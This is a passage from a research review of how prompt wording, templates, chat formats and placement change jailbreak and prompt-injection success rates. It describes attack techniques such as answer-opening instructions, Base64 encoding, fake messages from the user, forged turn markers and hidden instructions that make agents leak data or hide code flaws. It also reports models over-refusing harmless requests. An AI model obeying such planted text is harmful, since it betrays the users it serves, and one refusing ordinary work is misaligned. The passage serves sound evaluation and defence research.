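The easiest way to check that a rewording keeps the original meaning is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Anonto and colleagues accepted a rewording if its embedding's similarity to the original's was at least 0.60, out of a maximum of 1. That is a loose requirement. "How do I pick a lock?" and "How do I stop someone picking my lock?" share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings would probably be close, but they ask for opposite things. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically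 Related Natural Prompts?*, warn that an attacker could deliberately write a prompt that scores as similar but means something quite different.

An entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, is somewhat better suited to checking whether a reworded request keeps its meaning. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, used one to check 2,134 requests after cutting each down to its core topic, and inspected 100 of the results by hand. Neither check resolves the difficulty that shortening a request can remove the instruction. Cutting "Create a list of healthy snacks" to "healthy snacks" leaves only a topic, so if the model being tested handles the two differently, it may be responding to the missing instruction.

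Zhou and colleagues used Claude to judge whether each rewording kept the original intent. Of the paraphrases, 92% passed, as did 94% of the translations and 94% of the mixtures, but only 82% of the indirect versions passed, because some had become abstract questions. When only the rewordings that passed were counted, the share of requests that succeeded at least once fell from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not change for GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek-V3. This is good evidence that lost meaning did not create the effect. The main weakness is that Claude judged both the meaning and the answers, so the same blind spot could affect both.

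Panda and Rai told the rewriting model to preserve the meaning of the requests. They checked their judge against human labels, but that judge rated answers, so the check can't show that the rewritten requests kept their meaning. Galisai and colleagues also relied on instructions to the rewriting model and report no separate check that the meaning was preserved.

Telling the judge the original request or goal can make up for some of this drift in meaning. Zhou and colleagues showed their judge the original request, and Golchin and Wetter gave theirs a description of the original harmful goal. If a rewording has become harmless, such a judge should count a harmless answer as a failed attack. Drift then makes the model look safer than it is, but it does not create false successes.

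The humanities benchmark lacks this protection. Its three judge models received only the answer, with instructions to mark it unsafe when in doubt. The same instructions applied to original and rewritten requests, but they probably inflate the ASR of the rewrites more, because an essay on a theological debate leaves more room for doubt than a flat refusal. All three judges were also among the 31 target models. The gap in ASR is so large that judging errors are unlikely to explain all of it, but its exact size is unreliable.

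### Why wording affects refusals

Developers teach models to refuse by training them on harmful requests paired with refusals. The most common explanation for why wording matters is that these examples cover too few ways of asking.

The best evidence comes from experiments that change the training examples. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) compared models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I...?") with models trained to refuse the same requests phrased as instructions ("Write a guide to..."). The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often.

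Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found a similar gap when they turned requests into questions about the past. GPT-4o's ASR rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% with 20 past-tense attempts per request. Part of that rise must come from the extra attempts. But when they added past-tense examples to the training data of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, it learned to resist the rewording, as the explanation predicts. Future-tense versions worked less well than past-tense ones, which suggests that models treat historical questions as more innocent, which they sometimes are.

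A related explanation is that models learn to associate refusal with harmless words that appear in harmful training examples. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this by removing the harmful part of each training example. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. An open model with few built-in refusals rejected 4% of these harmless requests before safety training and 71% after training on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples. The rate fell to 45% as the wording moved further from the training examples.

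The same model also refused 96% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 general harmless examples in the training data with 248 that closely matched the wording of the harmful ones, and the refusal rate on GSM8K fell to 1%. The replacement also weakened the model's protection, raising the ASR on SORRY-Bench requests from 1.4% to 8.0%. The team identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, but changes this large are unlikely to be scoring errors. The experiment explains well why harmless requests come to be refused, at least in small models with simple safety training.

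Models may also learn that certain phrasings signal a harmless request. Xiao and colleagues found that 32 of 36 models complied more often with the full wording of benchmark requests, including phrases such as "create a list of", than with the bare topic. To test the cause, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless requests for lists, and it became much more likely to comply with harmful requests for lists. Training on requests for poems had the same effect on harmful requests for poems.

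However, narrow training can't be the whole explanation. If it were, models should be safest on the wordings developers know best, which include those in AdvBench and HarmBench. Yet in the study by Zhou and colleagues, neither Gemini model had a higher ASR on any rewording than on the original. Some rewordings probably lowered the ASR by making the request vaguer or harder for the model to understand.

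## Changing the text wrapped around the request

In a full attack prompt, the harmful request is often only a small part of what the model reads. Up to four other things can surround it:

- a system prompt, in which whoever runs the model sets its role and rules
- an instruction about how the answer should begin
- the attack wording, such as a fictional scene or a coded version of the request
- chat-format markers, which show where each speaker's turn starts and ends

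The tester writes the first three, and software normally adds the markers without showing them to the user. The model receives everything as one long text, so any part can affect whether it refuses. The ASR that a paper reports for a particular attack therefore measures the effect of all the parts together.

### Three parts with an on/off switch

In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025), Machado, Macedo and colleagues at IBM Research measured the effect of leaving out one part of a prompt. They built prompts from the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, with three parts they could include or omit: a system prompt, an answer-opening instruction and an attack. For most models, the system prompt described a cautious and harmless assistant. The instruction was to open with an agreeable phrase if the model knew the answer, and otherwise to reply that it didn't know.

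The study used four attacks. The Base64 attack rewrites the request in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The adversarial-token attack adds a string of near-gibberish that a search program found by trial and error. Emotional blackmail claims that the user will die if the model doesn't answer. Best-of-N sends 100 scrambled versions of each request, with shuffled letters and random capitals, and keeps the most harmful answer. Best-of-N therefore gives an any-success ASR, while the other three give a one-shot ASR.

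Machado and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a model's ASR stays the same however the prompt is built. Their seven target models were all open models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 8 billion parameters. For safety, some had been trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), some on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and Llama 2 and Llama 3 on both examples and human ratings.

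A judge model scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), and a score of 3 or more counted as a success. Three people also labelled 52 of the answers, and they agreed closely with the judge and each other (kappa = 0.885).

To check whether a change in scores was larger than chance would produce, the team used the Mann-Whitney test. The test takes every possible pair of one score *X* from the first set-up and one score *Y* from the second, and estimates

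Pr(*X* > *Y*) + ½ Pr(*X* = *Y*).

If the change made no difference, this should be close to one half. With 520 answers on each side there are 270,400 pairs, so even a small shift can be statistically significant. The test uses all five score levels, which is an advantage, but it treats the two sets of answers as unrelated even though both came from the same 520 requests. A paired test, which compares the two answers to each request, would have suited the design better.

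### Removing the answer-opening instruction

The instruction about how to begin the response made the largest difference. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for five of the models with and without that instruction. Both conditions included the system prompt and the attack.

| Target model | Base64 | Adversarial tokens | Emotional blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (SFT) | 96% to 0% | 95% to 54% | 85% to 49% |
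| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 12% to 0.7% | 19% to 33% | 9% to 23% |
| Mistral 7B (SFT) | 85% to 0% | 52% to 4% | 17% to 0.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23% to 0.5% | 10% to 1% | 4% to 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% to 0% | 0.1% to 0.1% | 0.1% to 0% |

Without the instruction, the Base64 attack's success rate fell below 1% on all seven models. A tester who left out that one sentence would have concluded that the attack doesn't work, even though it breaks one model almost every time when the sentence is included.

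An answer-opening instruction probably helps because a model writes its answer one word at a time, and each word depends on the ones before it. Machado and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Once a model has written an agreeable opening, a refusal is unlikely to follow.

This doesn't fully explain the zeros in the Base64 column. Without the instruction, small models may have failed to decode the request or answer it sensibly. The judge would give a garbled answer the same low score as a refusal, so a rate of zero could reflect weak ability as much as good safety training.

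On two attacks, Zephyr DPO instead became easier to break without the instruction. The most likely reason is that the instruction also tells the model what to say if it doesn't know the answer. Zephyr DPO used that reply in three of the four sample answers that Machado and colleagues publish for it. The instruction thus seems to have given Zephyr DPO a way to decline, even though it pushed some other models towards agreement. With adversarial tokens, removing the instruction reversed the order of Zephyr DPO and Vicuna, another of the seven models.

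### Removing the attack or the system prompt

Machado and colleagues also removed the attack and kept the other two parts. Zephyr SFT still gave harmful answers to 80% of the requests, so most of its 96% ASR under Base64 did not depend on the encoding. Base64 raised the ASR from 23% to 85% on Mistral SFT but lowered it from 57% to 8% on Vicuna, perhaps because Vicuna was poor at decoding. Measuring what an attack contributes requires a comparison that drops the attack but keeps the instruction.

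Removing the system prompt always had a smaller effect than the answer-opening instruction did at its strongest. Under Base64, the ASR rose by 5 to 9 points on three models, including Llama 2 (from 22% to 31%). It fell by 3 points on Zephyr SFT and did not change reliably on two others. The results for Vicuna are missing. Under emotional blackmail, the ASR rose by 4 to 9 points on four models but fell from 15% to 8% on a Mistral model trained with DPO. A cautionary system prompt therefore usually lowered the ASR.

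### How reliable the IBM results are

Some of the figures are consistent across tables and judges. Llama 2's ASR under the full set-up with Base64 is 22%, 23% and 24% in three of the paper's tables. The collapse without the answer-opening instruction also appears with a second judge, Llama Guard, which scored no attack as successful on any of the seven models. But Zephyr SFT's starting ASR was 58% with Llama Guard and 96% with the first judge, so the size of the fall depends heavily on the judge.

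The Best-of-N evidence is much weaker. For Zephyr DPO, the ASR with all three parts switched on is 34% in one table and 85% in another. The direction of some effects also depends on the judge. When the team removed the instruction, Vicuna's ASR fell from 100% to 72% according to the main judge but rose from 10% to 19% according to Llama Guard.

There are also reporting errors. Some columns mix percentages with fractions, so Vicuna's 57% appears as "0.57". On five models, the system-prompt results for adversarial tokens are identical to those for emotional blackmail, including the *p*-values, which looks like a copying mistake.

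The study also covers only one set of requests, and its models are small and at least two years old. Larger and newer models may respond differently to an instruction about how to open the answer. The switches also change more than the wording, since Base64 adds a decoding task and the instruction adds a permitted way to decline. The experiment is good evidence that an ASR depends on the whole prompt, but it can't show how much wording matters when the task stays the same.

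Machado and colleagues also surveyed 40 papers published between 2022 and 2025 that used ASRs, and found statistical analysis in only four. Two of these used it for something other than analysing ASRs, such as measuring agreement between human labellers. The other two, 5% of the sample, reported precision and recall. Even 5% may be an overestimate, because these measure how well a classifier performs and don't show whether a difference between two ASRs could be due to chance.

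The computing time required may be one reason so few teams compare set-ups. The IBM experiments took about 4,600 hours on high-end graphics processors, more than half of them spent searching for adversarial tokens.

### Safer or just more reluctant

The IBM team tested its system prompts only on harmful requests. A system prompt might lower the ASR by making the model better at recognizing harm, or by making it refuse more requests of every kind. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) separated these two effects in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty.

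The method needs two rates: the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, *H*, and the share of harmless requests that it refuses, *F*. The function *z* turns each share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The two measures are

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d′* means the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower *c* means the model is more likely to refuse in general.

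Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote system prompts for eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification, each at three levels of detail. They tested the prompts on 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without adding any attack to the requests.

The choice of priority mainly changed *c*, which averaged 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing. It was lower with the refusing prompts on all 13 models. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, lowering *c* from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. More detailed prompts also lowered *c*, from 0.51 to 0.36, while *d′* stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

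The result is fairly convincing for the ten open models, which received 850 requests under every prompt, but less so for the three leading commercial models, which received only 28 to 30 requests. A small model assigned the labels, and one human checker agreed with only 69% of a sample of 105. The "non-refusals" included clarifying questions as well as harmful answers, so these figures can't be read directly as attack success rates.

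Other recent papers report similar results. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that a safety-oriented system prompt raised one model's safety score from 59.0% to 78.5% and its refusals of harmless requests from 13.2% to 24.0%. If the safety score is the share of unsafe requests refused, *d′* rose only from about 1.3 to 1.5 while *c* fell from 0.44 to −0.04, so most of the apparent gain in safety came from a greater tendency to refuse requests of either kind. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a similar prompt improved safety on all three models tested but had mixed effects on harmless requests.

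The benefit also depends on how high the model's ASR was to begin with. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a test of AI agents, found that a warning in the prompt lowered the ASR for most models, but Claude models had little room to improve because their ASRs were already low. Two evaluations with different system prompts can therefore produce different gaps between models, as well as different ASRs.

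### Fixed slots and fitted text

Inserting every request word for word into the same template can produce awkward prompts, because the surrounding story suits some requests better than others. Kim, Na and Choi (2025), in *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts*, proposed the Embedded Jailbreak Template. In their method, GPT-4o rewrites parts of an existing template to suit each request while keeping the overall structure. A role-play template might then feature a forger for one request and a hacker for another.

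Combining 20 templates with 22 harmful requests gave 440 prompts. With simple instructions, GPT-4o refused to write 119 of them. More forceful and specific instructions eliminated the refusals, but the rewriting sometimes lost the point of the request. Given each finished prompt and the list of 22 requests, GPT-4o picked the right request for 381 of the 440 prompts (86.59%). The other 59 no longer clearly expressed the request they started from. A fixed slot avoids this problem because the request appears in full.

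Kim and colleagues compared embeddings of the fitted and fixed-slot prompts. Prompts from a single fitted template were roughly five times as spread out as those from a single fixed one. The method nearly guarantees this, since it changes more of the text for each request. They did not compare attack success, so it remains unknown whether fitted prompts succeed more often than fixed-slot ones.

Kim and colleagues compared the fitted prompts with prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection in which language models write the entire attack. On a scale from 1 (full refusal) to 4 (full compliance), GPT-4o's answers averaged 2.40 for the fitted prompts and 2.29 for WildJailbreak. Kim and colleagues call this average an attack success rate (ASR), but it isn't the share of attacks that succeeded. WildJailbreak drew more answers with the top score, so an ASR that counted only full compliance would have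 been higher for WildJailbreak.

The two sets also contained different harmful requests, and WildJailbreak had few about sexual content or child exploitation. GPT-4o wrote the fitted prompts, answered them and graded the answers. Under these conditions, a gap of 0.11 points is weak evidence of which kind of template is stronger.

The choice between fixed and fitted text also affects what a test measures. With fixed slots, the words around every request are identical, so a tester can attribute a difference in results between two templates to their wording. With fitted text, each template has 22 slightly different versions. This variation reduces the influence of any single phrase and probably resembles real attacks more closely, since an attacker can adapt a story to a goal. But another team needs all 440 finished prompts to reproduce the result, because the templates alone don't determine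 the exact wording.

### Errors in the chat format

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers separate the user's turns from the model's. Each developer has its own format, usually called a chat template, which is unrelated to attack templates. A company's servers add the markers for its commercial chatbot, but anyone testing an open model has to rely on their own software to add them, and it can easily get them wrong.

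A wrong format can weaken a model's refusals, because the model learned to refuse in conversations with the right format. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models from 2023 and 2024. Leaving out the format's markers made four open models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Replacing them with another developer's markers sometimes had a large effect and sometimes almost none. A careless tester could make the same changes by accident and blame the model for the result.

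The effect of the markers alone is hard to measure, as Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *ASCII Attack* with the newer model Gemma 4 31B. They sent it 640 prompts, half of which contained an attack, both with and without the correct format. Without the format, 77% of the answers to the attack prompts were useless, mostly because the model repeated itself endlessly, compared with 0.3% with the format.

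The judges were unreliable on this text. Removing the format raised the measured attack success rate under two of them, from 1.6% to 19.7% with Llama Guard 3, but lowered it from 25.6% to 13.4% under a third. Without the format, more than 80% of the responses that Llama Guard 3 classified as successful attacks were useless text. A search for refusal phrases was even less reliable, because endless repetition contains no refusal. Gu and colleagues conclude that their data can't show how the format affects attack success. Their result is also a reason to be cautious about the effect sizes in *ChatBug*, which relied on refusal phrases and a moderation model.

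Smaller mistakes can leave the answers readable and still change the ASR. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* describes tests with GCG, an attack that uses a model's internal calculations to search for a string of characters that makes it comply. Llama 2 begins each answer with an invisible space. The attack eventually succeeded on 63% of 100 requests when the test code ignored that space, and on 91% when the code handled it correctly. The mistake made the model look safer than it was and could not be seen in the visible text.

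The same paper varied the set-up for Llama 3.1 8B. GCG's any-success ASR was 77% with the chat format that the developer, Meta, recommends and 85% with the default format in a popular software library. Storing the model's numbers less precisely lowered the ASR from 77% to 71%. With only 100 requests, these differences of 6 to 8 points could be due to chance. Leaving out the system message had a much larger effect. It lowered the ASR to 47%, although removing a safeguard might be expected to raise it. But GCG searched for a new string in each set-up, so the attack text changed along with the format.

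*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a testing toolkit from an overlapping team, corrects several of these errors. It also stores the exact tokens the model received, including the markers. This matters because some chat formats insert the current date, so a test can change slightly from one day to the next even if nobody edits it.

The program that runs an open model can be another hidden source of differences. Among Gu and colleagues' eleven models, only Gemma 4 31B came without its own chat format and relied on the program to supply one. They suspected that a program update had caused a difference between two of their experiments, but both versions produced the same format, and the difference remains unexplained. They still recommend that testers publish the program's name and exact version with their results, and treat the format as unknown when an outside company hosts the model.

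## The wording of instructions planted in an AI agent's data

A jailbreak test has two parties, the attacker and the model. A prompt-injection test adds an innocent user, who asks an AI agent to do something ordinary, such as summarizing a web page or paying a bill. The attacker can reach the model only by planting text where the agent will read it, such as in a product review or an email.

### A success that a program can check

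Many of these tests use AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, Slack, banking and travel booking. The tester pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a stranger. This goal is the equivalent of the harmful request in a jailbreak test. The tester usually puts it into an attack template before planting it in the agent's data. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the goal.

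A program can often check whether an attack succeeded without reading the agent's answer, for example by checking whether money has left an account. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed five benchmarks and found that four relied mainly on fixed checks of this kind. Someone still has to read the answer when the attack targets the agent's opinion, such as when the attacker wants it to overlook a flaw in code it is reviewing.

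The reason for refusing is also different. Sending an email is harmless in itself, so the model has to detect that the instruction came from someone with no right to give it. Many attacks fail without a refusal. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined failed attacks in which the agent had read the planted text. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ignored the text in 81% of these cases and explicitly refused in fewer than 1%. The newer GPT-5.4 refused in a third of cases and ignored the text in the rest.

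An attack can also fail because the agent never opens the file or page with the planted text. Such a failure is not evidence about the wording, so Guo and colleagues left those runs out of their attack success rates.

### Four phrasings and a bank account

In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) compared four attack templates on GPT-4o, using AgentDojo's banking tasks. The attacker's goal was to make the agent email the user's personal data to an outside address. One template presented this goal as an item on a to-do list, two included an order to disregard earlier instructions, and one was disguised as an important message from the user.

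The fake message from the user worked best. Choosing the most effective template for each task raised the attack success rate by only another 2.5 percentage points, so the four templates seem to have succeeded on largely the same tasks. By contrast, the rewordings that Zhou and colleagues tested often succeeded on different requests.

The fake message also addressed the model by name and included the user's name. With both names correct, the ASR was 16.8%, compared with 12.7% for generic terms and 11.1% when either name was wrong. These differences are small. The paper's main test paired 16 user tasks with four versions of the goal, for 64 cases. If the wording comparisons used the same cases, correct names gave the attacker two or three more successes than generic terms, and choosing the best template for each task added one or two.

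What the attacker asked for mattered far more. With the same template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of cases when the attacker asked for details such as the account balance and address, and in none when the attacker asked only for the password.

### Altered versions that did worse

Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, tested 89 attack templates, each in its original form and in 11 altered versions, and ran every version once on each of 28 models. They hid the instructions in a blog post as white text on a white background and had an agent summarize the post. The instructions told the agent to look up a confidential project detail and send it to the attacker's server, whose log showed whether the attack had worked.

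The original form had the highest attack success rate (ASR), at just over 12%. A version that only added display codes at the start was almost as successful. The ASR fell as the alterations grew heavier, and text in binary code failed, apparently because no model could decode it.

One likely reason is that the planted text listed several exact steps, including building and visiting a web address. A harmful request can be loosely paraphrased and still draw a harmful answer, but changing these steps might keep the data from reaching the attacker. Rall and colleagues point out that altered versions could still help an attacker get past a security filter. Their agent had no such filter, so the experiment could show only how much altering the text weakened the attack.

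The ranking of wordings also depends on a few vulnerable models. The ASR was 72% for Grok 4 and zero for six of the 28 models. Every model faced the same 1,068 attacks, so Grok 4, Mercury and Qwen3 235B together account for about three-fifths of all successful attacks.

### Tailoring the text to the user's task

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on copies of six popular websites. The planted text was written to persuade the agent to click a button or link leading to the attacker's site, and a single click counted as a success. The benchmark combined 18 user tasks with 35 templates, each pairing one of seven persuasion principles with one of five known ways of manipulating a model. Across six models, 948 of 3,780 attacks (25%) succeeded.

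The choice of persuasion principle had a moderate effect. Each principle appeared in 540 runs, and attack success rates calculated from the success counts ranged from 18% for appeals to a shared identity to 32% for claims that other people had already complied.

In a separate experiment, the team tailored the planted text to the user's task. They changed at most 20% of the wording, for example by replacing a general phrase about viewing "this content" with one about the details of the event. Successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on the calendar site and from 14 to 35 out of 210 on the food-delivery site.

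Korgul and colleagues warn that the sample is small and that the result should not be generalized to all prompt injections. The 210 runs per site all come from one user task, repeated with 35 templates on six models. The effect also varied between models. On the food-delivery site, tailoring raised the ASR for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0% to 31%, left GPT-5 at 0%, and slightly lowered the ASR for DeepSeek-R1.

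The choice of tasks is also puzzling, because the paper calls them the two most vulnerable in the benchmark, but their ASRs before tailoring were 3.3% and 6.7%, far below the average of 25%. Tasks that start so low have more room to rise, so a multiplier of five or six may not hold for tasks where the attack already works fairly often.

### The same text in another place

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found no effect of phrasing in attacks on AI agents that automatically review code changes proposed by outsiders on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An outsider can plant text in the description of a proposed change or add a configuration file to the change itself. The agent's software loads that file as if it were instructions from the project's owner.

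The team tried two attacks in both places. One was meant to steal an access credential, and the other told the reviewer not to report a certain kind of security flaw. For each attack in each place, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote ten paraphrases that kept the goal but varied the phrasing, the order of the sections and the innocent text around the instruction. Every paraphrase in the configuration file succeeded, and every one in the description failed.

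This experiment tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two attacks, with one run per paraphrase. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%. The original wording had also succeeded every time in the file and failed every time in the description, so the model's behavior was probably too far from borderline for a paraphrase to change it.

The placement of the instructions also mattered on some other models, but not all. Isbarov and colleagues made 14 matched comparisons across seven models. In ten of those comparisons, the attack worked from the configuration file but not from the description. Both attacks worked on GPT-4o mini from either place, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 resisted attack from the file as well. The surrounding software also mattered. On Hugging Face, the credential theft succeeded from the description in all five runs, although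 the same text failed in all five on GitHub.

Other studies also moved identical text from one place to another:

- Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 followed an instruction 2.6 times as often in a project's documentation as in its code or data files.
- Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put the text either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the agent what the tool does. Moving it from the output to the description raised the ASR from 9% to 75% for Gemini 3 Flash and lowered it from 55% to 7% for GPT-4.1.
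- On TRAP's copy of LinkedIn, the ASR was 52% for text in the relevant person's profile and 4% for text in a random post. The agent had more reason to read the profile, so part of this gap may reflect attention rather than trust.

Sakib and colleagues found that the riskier place for planted instructions varied by model, which rules out a simple list of dangerous places. The models differed even more in which of the attacker's goals they would carry out.

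### Old attacks and newly written ones

The phrasing comparisons described so far mostly used fixed templates or mechanical variations on them, but a real attacker can write new instructions after seeing earlier ones fail.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how much this helps in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), which tested the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks had an ASR of 11%. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack had an ASR of 81%, and the new attacks also worked in the other three AgentDojo settings.

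Testing on fresh tasks makes it unlikely that the gain came from a lucky choice of attack. But CAISI compared whole attacks without publishing their text, so the 70-point difference can't be attributed to phrasing alone. In a separate test of five goals, trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average attack success rate from 57% to 80%.

Newer models show a similar gap between old and new attack text. Guo and colleagues trained a small model to write injections, rewarding it when they worked on GPT-4o, then tested its injections on GPT-5.4. These succeeded in 33% of 30 test cases, while three standard templates planted in the same places never succeeded. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro behind a filter that reduced a fixed attack's ASR to zero, but newly generated attacks still reached 8%.

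These results cast doubt on the low ASRs of the latest models. One fixed text had an ASR of at most 2.6% on GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in all three of Guo and colleagues' test environments. In one of those environments, the same text had an ASR of 0.3% on GPT-5.4, but the newly written injections later succeeded against that model there. A fixed template can show that one place is riskier than another for a given model, but a result near zero is little evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

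### When phrasing decides the outcome

Wording matters only if the agent reads the planted text while it can still act. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) limited GPT-4o mini to five turns. The attack success rate was 60% when the text appeared at the first step and 0% when it appeared at the fourth or fifth, perhaps because the agent had too few turns left. Guo and colleagues varied the order in which GPT-5.4 read four sources and found only small differences, between 3.5% and 6.8%.

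The text must also contain a clear request. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested attacks that plant false information in an agent's long-term memory, using five wordings in each of four layouts. Success depended heavily on the wording and little on the layout. On GPT-5.4, an explicit request to save the information worked 97.5% of the time, while phrasing it as a note worked 2.5% of the time. On Claude Haiku 4.5, success rates ranged from 0% to 24% depending on the wording. GitInject found the opposite, but its paraphrases all gave a direct instruction. A note may fail because it doesn't tell the agent to do anything.

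Guo and colleagues measured the effects of placement and wording on the same scale, using GPT-4o. They first moved a fixed template from a random place to the type of place that had worked best in training, then kept that placement and replaced the template with newly written text.

| Test cases | Fixed template, random place | Fixed template, best place | New text, best place |
|---|---|---|---|
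| Attacker's goals not seen in training | 25.6% | 34.7% | 62.7% |
| User's tasks not seen in training | 38.8% | 77.1% | 81.8% |

Either wording or placement can have the larger effect. In the first row, new wording added 28 points and a better place added 9. In the second row, new wording added 5 points and a better place added 38. Better wording had little to add in the second row because the fixed template already worked most of the time in the best place.

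The placement of a planted instruction decides the outcome when the software or the model treats everything in one location as an order and everything in another as data. Wording matters more when the model has to work out from the text who is speaking. That would explain why the best of Alizadeh and colleagues' four templates posed as the user. The text that broke GPT-5.4 also forged the marker that opens a user's turn, so that words planted in a document looked like a new message from the user.

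## Telling a wording effect from chance and from judge error

Most jailbreak tests, unlike many prompt injection tests, rely on a judge to assess the model's answer. Two templates can get different ASRs even if their wording made no difference to the model. The model may have answered differently by chance, one template may have had more attempts, or the judge may have made more mistakes on one template's answers.

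### Chance in the target model

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model treats the same request differently when the wording stays the same. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, without attack templates, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, five at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word.

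A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the target model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label over the 20 runs.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also compared smaller numbers of runs with the most common label of all 20. A single run agreed with that label on 92.5% of requests, the majority of three runs on 95.1%, and the majority of ten on 97.8%. In a separate comparison with five runs at the same temperature, a single run agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at 1.0. Larsen therefore recommends one run per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. All these agreement rates are slightly too high, because each small sample is part of the larger one it is compared with.

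Some of the instability came from the middle label, partial help. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests had mixed labels, but only 11.4% did when partial help counted as a refusal. The instability was also concentrated in certain topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests about copyrighted text were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed), while none of the 15 self-harm requests were.

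With an agreement of 92.5%, the ASR from a single run can be off by less than 7.5 points, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Suppose a tester has 100 requests. The model always refuses 80 of them and complies with the other 20 half the time. If the tester runs the same template twice, the two runs will disagree on about ten requests, but their ASRs will differ by more than six points only about 4% of the time.

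Chance is therefore a bigger problem for claims about individual requests than for claims about averages. A tester who ran two templates once each could see ten requests change outcome and attribute the changes to the wording, even though rerunning the first template would have changed just as many. Zhou and colleagues guarded against this mistake by rerunning the original wording.

The choice of requests adds more uncertainty. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that 75 successes on 150 requests are compatible with a true rate from 42% to 58%. Two templates tested on the same 150 requests share some of this sampling error, so a tester can often be surer of the difference between their success rates than of either rate.

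### One attempt against many

Unequal numbers of attempts can create much larger gaps. Huang and colleagues compared a method that generated 392 answers per request with one that generated a single answer. The method with 392 answers won without changing the wording of the requests. It generated eight answers at each of 49 settings that control how the model's words are sampled.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 with 49 answers per request at every setting. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but gave others a small chance where they had almost none before, and those small chances added up over 49 attempts. Changing the settings mostly did not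 make a typical attempt more likely to succeed, although the original paper had suggested that it did.

They then tested repetition alone by sending Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 unaltered requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for the same model with one attempt per request. The best of their 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 attempts per request, reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Many of those jailbreaks may therefore have added little or nothing beyond the effect of repetition.

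The 83% is a poor estimate of the model's real weakness, because many of the requests weren't clearly harmful and 2.0 is an unusually high temperature. The judge also differed from the one in the original study. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. They sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, which had refused all of them on a single attempt. After 100 attempts per request, a model judge counted 50% of the requests as broken, and one team member who read the responses informally put the figure at about 42%. A search for refusal phrases gave 100%.

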